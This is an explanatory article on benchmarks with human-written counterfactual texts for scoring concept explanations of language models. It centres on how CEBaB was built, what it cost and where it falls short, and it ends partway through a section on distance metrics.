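# Benchmarks with human-written counterfactuals for testing concept explanations of language models

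## Concept effects and how explanations were tested before 2022

A concept explanation of a language model is a claim about how much some property of a text changes the model's output. The property must be one people can name and label, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review or the gender of a job applicant in a cover letter. These claims are difficult to check because a neural network's weights contain no list of the properties it responds to. One way is to have a person rewrite a text so that only one property changes, run the model on both versions, and compare the change in its output with the change the explanation predicted. Benchmarks for language models based on this principle date from 2022, though the ideas about cause and effect behind them are older.

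Suppose a classifier reads a restaurant review and predicts the reviewer's rating, from one to five stars. It predicts four stars for "The risotto was superb, but we waited an hour for it." How much does that prediction depend on what the review says about the food?

### What a concept effect is

The classifier is the explained model, the one whose predictions someone wants to explain. Its full output is a vector of class probabilities, one per star rating, which add up to one. For the risotto review, the vector might be (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.25), with four stars the most probable class. Food quality is a concept that can be positive, negative or unknown (when the text doesn't mention food). The counterfactual text is the review as it would have read if the food had been bad and the rest of the evening the same: "The risotto was bland, and we waited an hour for it." The editor also has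 to change "but" to "and", so changing one concept can require changing more than one word.

Suppose the model's output on the rewritten review is (0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05). The effect of the change is the difference between the two vectors, (+0.15, +0.25, +0.10, −0.30, −0.20). As an expected number of stars, the prediction falls from 3.70 to 2.45. In symbols, with $N$ for the explained model and $x_{C=c}$ for a text in which concept $C$ has the value $c$, the individual causal concept effect is

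$$\text{ICaCE} = N(x_{C=c'}) - N(x_{C=c})$$

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses this working definition for its benchmark of restaurant reviews, which crowdworkers rewrote one aspect at a time. Its theoretical definition replaces the first term with an average over all the texts that the same diner might have written if the food had been worse and the evening otherwise the same. In practice, the benchmark uses a single rewritten review in place of that average.

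Averaging the individual effects over a set $D$ of such pairs gives the causal concept effect:

$$\text{CaCE} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\left[N(x_{C=c'}) - N(x_{C=c})\right]$$

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, introduced this quantity for image classifiers, in the form

$$\text{CaCE} = E[N(x)\mid do(C=1)] - E[N(x)\mid do(C=0)]$$

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, $do$ marks an intervention that sets the concept to a value. Without it, $E[N(x)\mid C=1]$ is the average output over texts that happen to have the concept, which can differ a lot from the average under the intervention.

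A causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, helps show why. For restaurant reviews, arrows run from the evening at the restaurant to the concepts (food, service, ambiance, noise), from the concepts to the text, and from the text to the model's output. Researchers know the last arrow completely because they can run the model on any text, but they know very little about the earlier arrows. A confounder is a factor that influences both the concept under study and the text or outcome, and so distorts simple comparisons. A mediator is a concept through which another concept has part of its effect.

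The graph also has room for a second outcome, which is easy to mix up with the first: the rating that people give, as opposed to the rating that the model predicts. Abraham and colleagues measured the effect of each concept on both. Crowdworkers rated the original and rewritten reviews, and the researchers trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to predict the ratings. The average shifts in stars when a concept went from negative to positive were:

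| Concept | Shift in people's ratings | Shift in BERT's predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

They describe the two sets of numbers as well aligned, which is fair for food and noise. But for service and ambiance, the model's rating shifts over a third more than people's ratings do. An explanation that gave service an effect of 0.98 stars would match the readers' ratings but understate the effect on the model's. A test of explanations therefore has to treat the model's own shift as the correct answer, even where the model's behaviour is mistaken or prejudiced.

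### Why comparing averages gives the wrong answer

The cheapest way to estimate a concept's effect is to collect reviews with good food and reviews with bad food, average the model's predictions in each group, and subtract. A small example with made-up numbers shows how this fails. Let a model start from 2 stars, add 1 star if the text praises the food, and add 1 star if it praises the service. The true effect of food is then exactly 1.0 for every review. Now suppose that good service occurs in 80% of the good-food reviews and in 20% of the bad-food reviews:

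- average prediction with good food: 2 + 1 + 0.8 = 3.8
- average prediction with bad food: 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2
- difference: 1.6

The surplus of 0.6 is the effect of service (1 star) times the gap in how often good service occurs (0.8 − 0.2). Collecting more reviews does not shrink it. A model that ignored food and gave 2 stars plus 1 for good service would still appear to have a food effect of 0.6.

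How to interpret the 1.6 depends on why food and service are correlated. If well-run restaurants tend to have both good kitchens and good waiters, management is a confounder, and the extra 0.6 is not an effect of food. If instead a good meal makes diners write more kindly about the waiter, service is a mediator, and better food would raise the predicted rating by 1.6 once the rest of the review had changed with it. A counterfactual text that changes the food and holds the service fixed gives 1.0 in both cases, which measures how the model responds to what the text says about food.

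Goyal and colleagues motivate their work with a similar example from image classification. Cars and bicycles tend to appear together in the training photographs, with a correlation of 0.8, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars, so editing the cars out barely changes the bicycle score. An explanation method based on correlations can still name "car" as a reason for the bicycle prediction.

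The toy example is easy to fix by comparing only reviews with the same service. Good food then gets 4 stars against 3, or 3 against 2, a difference of 1.0 each time. But this requires a label for every concept that matters. Goyal and colleagues saw no hope of accounting for all the confounders in natural images, and the problem seems no easier for text.

### The missing text, and why looking inside does not replace it

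A diner writes one review of an evening at a restaurant, and there is no review by the same diner of the same evening with worse food. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) connects this to what the statistician Paul Holland in 1986 called the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that only one of the two outcomes ever occurs in any given case. In medicine, the missing outcome is the patient's response to the treatment not taken. Researchers can get a language model's response to any text by running the model, but they don't have the counterfactual review to use as input.

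Deleting the relevant words from a text does not produce a proper counterfactual, as Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) explain in *CausaLM* using a news commentary about Donald Trump. A classifier could probably still tell whom the article discusses after his name was deleted, because the choice of politician also affects the topics, the adjectives and the other people in the text. A proper counterfactual would require rewriting all of these. The researchers judged that people could do this but that it would be too expensive for large datasets, and that the text generators of 2020 were not good enough.

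Another approach looks for the concept inside the network and needs no new texts. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict some property of the input from the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that probes cannot directly measure causal properties. They construct a simple network in which a probe recovers information that, by design, does not affect the output.

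Their alternative is to intervene on the network's internal state. For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one internal location holds the sum of the first two. Researchers can test this by running the network on (4, 5, 6), copying the state of that location, and pasting it in while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 12, because the partial sum is now 9 instead of 3. If the output stays at 6, the location has no influence on it here, even if a probe can read the partial sum there. A Stanford AI Lab post about this line of work describes a more modest use for probes, which is to pick promising locations for such tests.

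In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that BERT can encode information without relying on it much to predict words. They trained linear probes for six grammatical and semantic properties, then removed from the activations every direction that let a linear probe succeed, and measured how well BERT could still predict words. A probe could detect the beginning of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet word prediction accuracy was 94.0% before that information was removed and 94.2% after. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, the removal lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. By contrast, removing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

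The result for grammatical relations between words is less clear, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop could come from losing that many dimensions rather than from losing the grammatical information. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe did and how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy. Six properties is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase-boundary case is enough to show that a successful probe does not establish that the model uses the property.

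### How researchers tested explanations from 2018 to 2021

Researchers kept publishing explanation methods and needed some evidence that they worked. In 2022, Abraham and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had mostly correlated one method's output with the output of others, with no true effect to check against. But methods can share an error, as Goyal and colleagues' experiments show.

They made artificial images that each showed one bar, and trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The concept was the bar's colour, red or green. Because they controlled the drawing program, they could flip the colour of any bar, keep its position and width, and so compute the true effect exactly. When 60% of the horizontal and 40% of the vertical bars were red, the network ignored colour and the true effect was 0.00. The difference of averages was 0.21. A 2018 method called TCAV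 (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which estimates how sensitive a class score is to a step in the concept's direction inside the network, gave colour a score of 0.76. With 99% and 1% red bars the network did use colour, with a true effect of 0.58, and both methods returned 1.00. They agreed perfectly and were both far off. (TCAV's score is not a difference in probabilities, so the size of its error means less than the fact that it rated an irrelevant concept as important.)

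Goyal and colleagues proposed producing the missing counterfactuals with a generative model, a network that learns to create images with a chosen concept value. In the 99%/1% case, their estimate was nearly exact, at 0.59, when the model generated both images of each pair. When it started from a real image and generated only the counterfactual, the estimate was 0.30, about half the true effect. Explaining a particular prediction requires this second variant. They also tested the method on coloured digits and on objects pasted onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, where the true effects were known. They didn't have true effects for photographs of celebrities, so they used the output of another image generator, StarGAN, as a substitute reference, which would include any errors StarGAN made.

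Feder and colleagues carried the approach over to text. In one set of tests, software deleted all the adjectives from product and film reviews, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For gender and race, they extended a 2018 collection of 8,640 short template sentences, designed to detect bias, to 33,738 longer sentences from 42 templates. "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" has the gender counterfactual "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym", and the race counterfactual replaces Sara with Nia. The explained model was a BERT classifier that labelled the reviews as positive or negative and the template sentences by mood. They also varied how strongly the concept correlated with the label in the data, from almost no correlation ("balanced") to a clear one ("aggressive").

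The table compares the true effects with three estimates. CausaLM's estimate comes from a second copy of the language model trained to forget the concept. The other two come from the difference of averages and from nullspace projection, the removal technique that Elazar and colleagues also used.

| Concept and data | True effect | CausaLM | Difference of averages | Nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
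| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
| Adjectives, aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are all within 0.04 of the true effect, which is impressive for the large effects but less so for race in the balanced data, where the estimate is three times the true value. The difference of averages does poorly, but it was also calculated differently from the true effect. Feder and colleagues computed the true effect by taking the absolute change for each text and then averaging, whereas the baseline averages first and then takes the absolute value. If deleting adjectives makes the model rate some reviews lower and others higher, the changes add up in the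 first calculation and cancel in the second. That probably accounts for most of the gap between 0.397 and 0.01, since the share of adjectives barely correlates with the sentiment label in the balanced reviews. This is also a reason to score explanations text by text, because an average can be close to zero even when the concept matters in every case.

The larger limitation was that these tests could cover only concepts that software could change in a text, for example by deleting an adjective or swapping a name. Feder and colleagues also wanted to measure the effect of a review's topic, but they had no true effect to compare with, because changing the topic would have meant rewriting the text completely. They called their template data "still synthetic and somewhat unrealistic".

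A different kind of benchmark already existed for natural text. *ERASER* (2019), short for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning, brought together seven datasets in which human annotators had marked the snippets that support each correct label. It scored the snippets that a model extracted as its reasons, partly on their overlap with the human ones. But the human snippets show why a person thinks the label is right, so a model that reached the same label through an accidental cue would get a higher overlap score for pointing to the human's snippet than for revealing the cue. The benchmark also included separate measures of faithfulness, meaning whether the snippet drove the prediction, but *ERASER* described that problem as "ripe for additional research". Even a faithful snippet gives no estimate of how much the output would change if the food had been bad.

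### The first collections of texts edited by hand

Meanwhile, other researchers had started paying people to do the rewriting that Feder and colleagues thought too expensive, but for a different purpose. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, wanted classifiers that rely less on accidental patterns, such as an association between the word "horror" and negative film reviews. They asked crowdworkers to revise IMDb film reviews to express the opposite sentiment while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The workers revised 2,440 reviews, which the researchers divided into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

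They did the same for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Workers revised one sentence of a pair and left the other unchanged, which yielded 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing. The whole study cost $10,778.14, and the final data includes edits from 518 workers. Workers took about five minutes to revise a review.

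Classifiers of the time were less accurate on the edited text. A linear model trained on original reviews scored 80.0% on original reviews and 51.0%, about chance, on revised ones. BERT's accuracy dropped less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. On natural language inference, however, it fell from 72.2% to 39.7% when the first sentence of the pair was revised. Training on both originals and revisions removed most of this weakness in the sentiment models.

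Two of their side results matter when human edits are used as the reference for testing explanations. Each review went to two workers, and the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. So the instruction "make this positive, change nothing else" has many reasonable outcomes, and a single edited text is only one of them. BERT could also tell original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The editing evidently left traces besides the intended change, and a model being explained might react to those too.

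Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used edits only for testing. Specialists, in most cases the people who had built the dataset, made small changes to existing test items that would usually change the correct answer. In a reading test about wars, for example, they might swap the dates of two events to reverse their order. The study covered ten datasets, with 150 to 994 new items each and about 5,900 in all. Most items took one to three minutes to write, but those for grammatical parsing took fifteen.

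The main measure in Gardner and colleagues' study was consistency, the share of groups in which a model gets the original and all its edited versions right. BERT scored 93.8% on the original film reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. For a grammatical parser tested on which word a phrase like "with great urgency" belongs to, consistency was 17.3%. People did about as well on edited items as on originals in the four datasets where this was checked, so the lower model scores were not just a result of harder items. Gardner and colleagues noted that a contrast set can show that a model fails near a given example but cannot confirm that it succeeds.

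Kaushik and colleagues and Gardner and colleagues showed that people can produce thousands of targeted rewrites of natural text at a manageable cost. Neither group used the rewrites to score explanations, and the edits are poorly suited to it. Both groups compared a model's prediction with the correct label, while a test of explanations compares an estimated change in the model's output with the actual change. The edits also target the label itself. Turning a negative film review into a positive one can mean changing what it says about the plot, the acting and the ending, and even changing "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". The model's output will change across such a pair, but without a separate edit and a separate label for each concept, we can't tell how much of the change is due to the acting.

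## How the CEBaB benchmark was built

Unlike the earlier collections of edited texts, CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) has a separate edit and a separate label for each concept. Abraham and colleagues, a team of eight from the Technion, Stanford and Ghent University, started from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 American restaurants that diners had written in 2010 for OpenTable, a restaurant booking website. Between 31 January and 24 February 2022, crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, expanded these reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. Meta AI funded the work.

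### Three rounds of crowdwork

The workers edited the reviews, then labelled the concepts in each text, then rated each text as a whole. Abraham and colleagues illustrate the concept labels with an invented one-line review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, and noise is unknown because the text doesn't mention it.

In the editing round, a worker received a review and a goal, such as making the food negative. The worker then had to write the counterfactual text for that goal. Making a concept unknown means removing every hint about it. Each concept has three possible values and the original already has one of them, so four concepts allow eight edits:

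| Goal | Text | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Food negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Food unknown | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Ambiance negative | Excellent lobster, but lousy decor and rude waiter. | 3 |
| Ambiance unknown | Excellent lobster, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Service positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
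| Service unknown | Excellent lobster and decor. | 5 |
| Noise positive | Excellent lobster, decor, and music, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Noise negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 3 |

Real reviews are longer and messier, and many did not get all eight edits. The 2,299 originals have 12,790 edits, an average of about 5.6 each.

In the validation round, five workers judged whether each text was positive or negative about a concept, or marked it "unknown" if they couldn't tell. The label is the answer that at least three of the five chose. If no answer got three votes, the text is labeled "no majority" for that concept. In the rating round, five workers gave each text one to five stars, and the same majority rule applied. These stars measure readers' impressions of the text, since no diner had the experience that an edited review describes.

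The published data include the individual votes, which show how close some of the labels are. For "The food was average, but the service was terrible", three workers labelled the food negative, one positive and one unknown. The food therefore counts as negative, but it would have had no majority label if one of those three workers had voted differently.

The researchers recruited 254 workers who had done good work for them on earlier projects. Of these, 183 edited, 174 validated and 155 rated, so many of them did more than one job. The researchers tried to keep workers from validating their own edits, but this still happened 642 times. Leaving out those workers' votes would have affected the majority in only 24 cases, so the researchers kept the votes.

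### Edit pairs

An edit pair consists of two texts from the same original whose labels differ on exactly one concept. To get a reference effect, researchers run the explained model on both texts and subtract one output from the other. The original can be one of the two texts, but two edits can also form a pair. "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" and "Excellent decor, but rude waiter" differ only in food, which is negative in one and unknown in the other, so they show what happens when a complaint about the food disappears. Abraham and colleagues counted these pairs:

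| Concept | Negative / positive | Negative / unknown | Positive / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 898 | 1,316 | 1,291 |
| Service | 851 | 857 | 938 |
| Ambiance | 947 | 585 | 472 |
| Noise | 1,145 | 208 | 260 |

Food accounts for 3,505 of the 9,768 pairs and noise for 1,613, so a plain average over all pairs depends mostly on food and service. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) instead averages over 24 directed changes (six for each concept, which can move between three values). This gives a rare change, such as removing a complaint about noise, as much weight as a common one, although the estimate for the rare change is based on far fewer pairs.

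The noise row is puzzling. Most noise labels in the dataset are "unknown" (5,883 of 9,541), because few diners write about noise. When a review doesn't mention noise, a worker can add a complaint or a compliment about it, and each edit should form a pair with the original. Pairs with one "unknown" label should therefore be common, but there are only 468, compared with 1,145 that pair negative with positive. The counts would make more sense if they left out many pairs containing an original, but Abraham and colleagues' definition explicitly includes originals.

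### Training and test sets

CEBaB uses some texts to train the models that researchers want to explain and others to test the explanations. Abraham and colleagues kept each family, meaning an original review and all its edits, in the same set. Otherwise, a model could be trained on a lobster review with a rude waiter and then tested on the version with a friendly waiter.

They also put a whole family into the training set if any of its texts had no majority label. The development and test sets, with roughly 1,700 texts each, therefore contain only families on which readers mostly agreed. This makes the right labels clear, but it also means the benchmark tests explanations on clearer reviews than diners typically write. A method that does well on these reviews might do worse on vague or contradictory ones.

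The training set comes in two versions. The "inclusive" version contains all 11,728 texts, and the "exclusive" version contains 1,755, one drawn at random from each family. The researchers trained the models to be explained on the exclusive version. A model trained on the inclusive version could learn the effect of service by comparing pairs it wouldn't have in ordinary use, such as the same review with a rude waiter and with a friendly one, each with its star rating.

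Training on far fewer texts lowered BERT's test scores only slightly. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each star rating equal weight. In predicting the exact number of stars, BERT scored 0.70 when trained on the exclusive set and 0.73 when trained on the inclusive one. In distinguishing good reviews from bad ones, with three-star reviews left out, it scored 0.97 and 0.98, respectively.

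### How well the edits worked

Abraham and colleagues report that 99% of the edits have a majority label matching the editing goal, and that 88% of the texts have a majority star rating. They conclude that the workers were "extremely successful".

The published data do not seem to support the first figure, the 99% success rate. In the first sixteen families of the training data, the majority label misses the goal in 15 of 83 edits, or 18%. In eight of these misses, the worker was trying to hide a concept. For example, a worker cut a review down to "We loved our lunch at Chops" to make the food unknown, but most of the validators still took it as praise for the food. Sixteen families are a small sample, and the training set received the more ambiguous families, so the development and test sets may be better. Still, a 99% success rate would mean about one miss in 83 edits. The 99% may refer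 to agreement among validators, since about 98.6% of all concept labels in the dataset have a majority of some kind.

An edit that misses its goal causes little harm, because edit pairs depend on the labels, not the goals. For example, if "We loved our lunch at Chops" has a positive food label, it does not count as a text in which the food is unknown.

More worryingly, in all 83 edits in these families, the labels for the three concepts the worker wasn't supposed to change are identical to the original's, even where the text has clearly changed. Another worker made the food negative in the Chops review by writing that the diners hated their lunch and found the food disappointing. The rating dropped from five stars to one, but the service label is still positive. It's hard to see how five readers could find anything good about the service in that text. Most likely, validators judged only the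 target concept in each edited text, and the researchers copied the other labels from the original. In that case, the labels confirm that the target concept changed but not that everything else stayed the same, and a reference effect depends on both.

A pair that Abraham and colleagues drew at random for their appendix has the same problem. Both texts are edits of a review of Shorebreak. A worker asked to make the ambiance negative wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The edit meant to make the ambiance unknown reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of five validators labelled the ambiance negative in the first text, and three of five labelled it unknown in the second, so the texts form a valid edit pair. But the star rating rises from 1 to 5, whereas removing a complaint about ambiance raises readers' ratings by 0.91 stars on average.

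The two texts differ in the diner's overall verdict. A model that predicts one star for the first and five for the second is correct on both, yet the benchmark counts the whole shift as an effect of ambiance. It would then penalize an explanation method that correctly estimated a small effect of ambiance.

Other pairs in the same sample are much better. For a review of a Sunday jazz brunch, one worker praised the service and another called it the only bad spot, while the rest of the review hardly differs. The rating fell from 5 to 4, a believable effect for service. In a third case, a diner had remarked that a place was, at heart, a hotel restaurant. A worker made the review negative about noise by replacing that remark with "an extremely loud restaurant", but this deleted one opinion while adding another. The rating fell from 3 to 1.

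The researchers also measured how much text the workers changed. They used the edit distance, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. It is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common. The distances cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so workers often rewrote or removed most of a review. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a bad edit, since hiding the food in a review that is mostly about food means deleting most of it. An edit with a small distance may also not be clean. For example, replacing "hated" with "loved" in the Shorebreak text changes three of its 37 characters, a distance of 0.08.

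#### Two edits for the same goal

Two workers given the same review and the same editing goal usually write different texts, as Kaushik and colleagues had found with film reviews. CEBaB has 176 pairs of edits made from the same original with the same goal, which allow a direct check of whether these differences affect the star rating. In 132 pairs, both edits have a majority rating, and in most of these the two ratings differ by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues conclude that editing adds some noise but has no major impact on the final rating.

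That is reasonable for averages over many pairs, where such differences largely cancel out, but less reassuring for individual texts, on which the benchmark bases its main score. One star is more than the average change in readers' ratings when a complaint about service is turned into praise (0.98 stars) or when the same is done for noise (0.72). For a single review, the choice between two acceptable edits can therefore matter as much as the concept itself. The check also compares readers' ratings, whereas the reference effect is the difference in a model's output, which might vary more or less.

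#### Traces of the editor

The researchers split the data by family, not by worker, so the same person's edits can appear in both the training and test sets. A model could then learn workers' styles if they were recognisable. To test for this, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to guess which worker had written a text. With the five most productive workers as candidates, it was right 27% of the time, compared with 16% for random guessing. With fifteen candidates, the figures were 11% and 7%. The researchers call the predictive power of worker identity negligible, which seems about right, although both accuracies are somewhat better than chance.

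But this test would miss any habits that all editors share and diners don't, such as adding a short sentence about noise at the end of a review. Such habits would set the edited texts apart as a group without making any single worker stand out. Kaushik and colleagues tested for shared traces by using BERT to distinguish edited film reviews from originals. A similar test on CEBaB would be more informative, because the reference effect for an original and its edit includes any change in the model's output caused by the editing itself.

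### Average effects for readers and for BERT

When a concept goes from negative to positive, as the previous section showed, the gap between readers and BERT is largest for service, at 0.98 stars against 1.42. Abraham and colleagues also report what happens when a complaint or a compliment disappears from the text:

| Concept | Complaint removed, readers | Complaint removed, BERT | Praise removed, readers | Praise removed, BERT |
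|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.37 | +1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | +0.91 | +0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | +0.91 | +0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | +0.48 | +0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

For every concept, removing a complaint raises the rating more than removing praise lowers it, though for noise the difference is tiny in readers' ratings. In this table, BERT's ratings change about as much as readers' ratings or less, and the changes for service are nearly the same for both.

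This makes the large gap for service in the negative-to-positive comparison look suspicious. If a review exists in all three versions, the effect of going from negative to unknown plus the effect of going from unknown to positive must equal the effect of going directly from negative to positive. For service, BERT's average effects for the two steps add up to 1.34 (0.89 + 0.45), close to its direct effect of 1.42. The readers' averages add up to 1.44 (0.91 + 0.53), but their direct effect is only 0.98. The same mismatch appears for the other three concepts.

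The most likely reason is that each average covers a different set of reviews, because few families contain all three versions of a concept. The readers' averages also cover the whole dataset, including the texts BERT was trained on, while BERT's averages may cover only part of it. So part of the gap for service could come from this difference in coverage. A cleaner comparison would use the same pairs for readers and BERT.

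### What it cost

Abraham and colleagues paid workers $0.25 for each edit and $0.35 for each batch of ten texts that they validated or rated. They published these rates without a total, but a rough sum is easy to work out:

- 12,790 edits at $0.25 each: about $3,198
- five validations for each of 15,089 texts, at 3.5 cents each: about $2,641
- five ratings for each of 15,089 texts, at 3.5 cents each: about $2,641

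The total comes to roughly $8,500. Each counterfactual cost 25 cents to write and 35 cents to check, so more of the money went to labels than to writing.

The sum leaves out Amazon's commission, trial rounds, any work the researchers rejected, and their own time. It also assumes that one validation covered all the concepts in a text. If workers instead received 3.5 cents for each concept and validated every concept label in the dataset, validation would have cost about $8,200 and the whole project about $14,000.

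Either way, the amount is similar to the $10,778 that Kaushik and colleagues spent, and small for a research project. Feder and colleagues had judged in 2020 that human rewriting would cost too much for large datasets, but a benchmark turned out not to need a very large one. Researchers can also run any new model on the existing pairs to get its reference effects, without paying for new edits. A new subject or a new set of concepts, however, would mean paying for all three rounds again. The edits would also cost more for texts such as medical records, which require expert editors, whereas almost anyone can plausibly edit a restaurant review.

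### What the benchmark covers

CEBaB has only one task, predicting the star ratings of short English restaurant reviews. The longest text in the training data has 326 characters. In the dataset's documentation, Abraham and colleagues call it "highly limited" for real-world uses and write that they made no effort to cover restaurants, cuisines or regions evenly. Nearly half of the original reviews (1,076 of 2,299) are about Italian restaurants, and four other cuisines make up the rest. The researchers endorse using the dataset only for scientific experiments on sentiment analysis and tests of causal explanation methods.

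For the second use, the narrow choice of restaurants probably matters less than the choice of concepts. The researchers fixed the four concepts in advance, but diners also care about other things, such as price. One review in the training data complains about paying $21 for a chicken leg. Because price has no label, an edit can change what a review implies about prices without the change appearing in the labels. An explanation method that discovers concepts by itself also gets no credit for finding that the model reacts strongly to prices.

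The three values are also coarse. "Negative" covers both a bland soup and food poisoning, and a review with praise for the starter and complaints about the dessert must still get one of the three values. The reference effect of changing the food from positive to negative therefore depends on how harsh the editor chose to be. A method given only the concept and its two values cannot predict that choice.

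Improving any of the four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise level) also raises the star rating on average, as one would expect, so an explanation method can often get the direction of an effect right without learning anything about the model. CEBaB also lacks a concept that should have no effect, like the colour of the bars in Goyal and colleagues' experiments. A method that exaggerates the effects of irrelevant concepts could therefore do fairly well on CEBaB and still mislead someone who wants to know whether a hiring model reacts to an applicant's gender.

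CEBaB's causal graph has no arrows between concepts, so no concept acts through another. In a real restaurant, loud music can lead a diner to describe the ambiance less favorably, but the editing instructions require a worker who adds loud music to a review to leave the ambiance as it was. The benchmark therefore measures only a concept's direct effect. It can't test whether an explanation method handles mediators correctly, and it counts any indirect effect that a method includes as an error.

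### Whether anyone has built a second one

No other human-edited dataset of this kind seems to have followed. *MCCE* (2024), which proposes an explanation method and tests it on CEBaB, describes the benchmark as the only known dataset with human-verified approximate counterfactual texts. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reviews 66 studies and describes producing high-quality counterfactuals by hand as slow and expensive. CEBaB's price suggests that money is not the only obstacle, at least for everyday subjects. Researchers also have to recruit reliable workers, write instructions that keep the other concepts fixed, and collect many labels for every text.

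Later test sets have mostly used software to produce the counterfactuals. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) introduced EEEC+, a synthetic dataset in which researchers can change a concept directly to get an exact counterfactual. *LIBERTy* (2026) covers workplace violence, disease detection and CV screening, and takes its reference effects from specified causal models instead of human edits.

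CEBaB is still used, though not always for its original purpose. Abraham and colleagues also distribute an "observational" training set, which, like the exclusive training set, has 1,755 texts. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses only this set, as a source of reviews with concept labels, and does not use the counterfactuals.

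## How an explanation is scored against a counterfactual pair

Scoring an explanation method against edit pairs takes four steps:

1. Compute the reference effect for each pair, by subtracting the explained model's output for the starting text from its output for the other one.
2. Give the explanation method the starting text and the wanted change, such as "food from positive to negative", and collect its estimate of the effect. The method doesn't get the second text.
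3. Measure the distance between the estimate and the reference effect.
4. Average the distances over many pairs.

Abraham and colleagues call the result the ICaCE-Error. With $N$ for the explained model, $\mathcal{E}$ for the explanation method and $D$ for the set of pairs, it is

$$\text{ICaCE-Error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\text{Dist}\big(N(x_{C=c'})-N(x_{C=c}),\ \mathcal{E}(x_{C=c},c')\big)$$

A lower error is better, and 0 means every estimate was exactly right. The reference effects are specific to one trained model, so Abraham and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points, computed new reference effects each time, and averaged the errors.

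### Three distances

The formula leaves the distance open, and Abraham and colleagues report three. With $r$ for the reference effect, $e$ for the estimate, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for the norm (the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries), they are

$$\text{L2}=\lVert r-e\rVert,\qquad \text{Cos}=1-\frac{r\cdot e}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert},\qquad \text{ND}=\big|\,\lVert r\rVert-\lVert e\rVert\,\big|$$

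L2 depends on both the direction and the size of the estimate. The cosine distance depends only on direction and runs from 0 (same direction) through 1 (at right angles) to 2 (opposite). The norm difference, ND, compares only the sizes.

Take the risotto review again, for which the model's output was (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.25). Suppose a harsher editor rewrites the food as inedible, and the output becomes (0.30, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05). The reference effect is (0.25, 0.25, 0, −0.30, −0.20), with a norm of √0.255, or about 0.505. Four possible estimates get these scores:

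| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the effect | 0.252 | 0 | 0.252 |
| Twice the effect | 0.505 | 0 | 0.505 |
| All zeros | 0.505 | undefined | 0.505 |
| The exact opposite | 1.010 | 2 | 0 |

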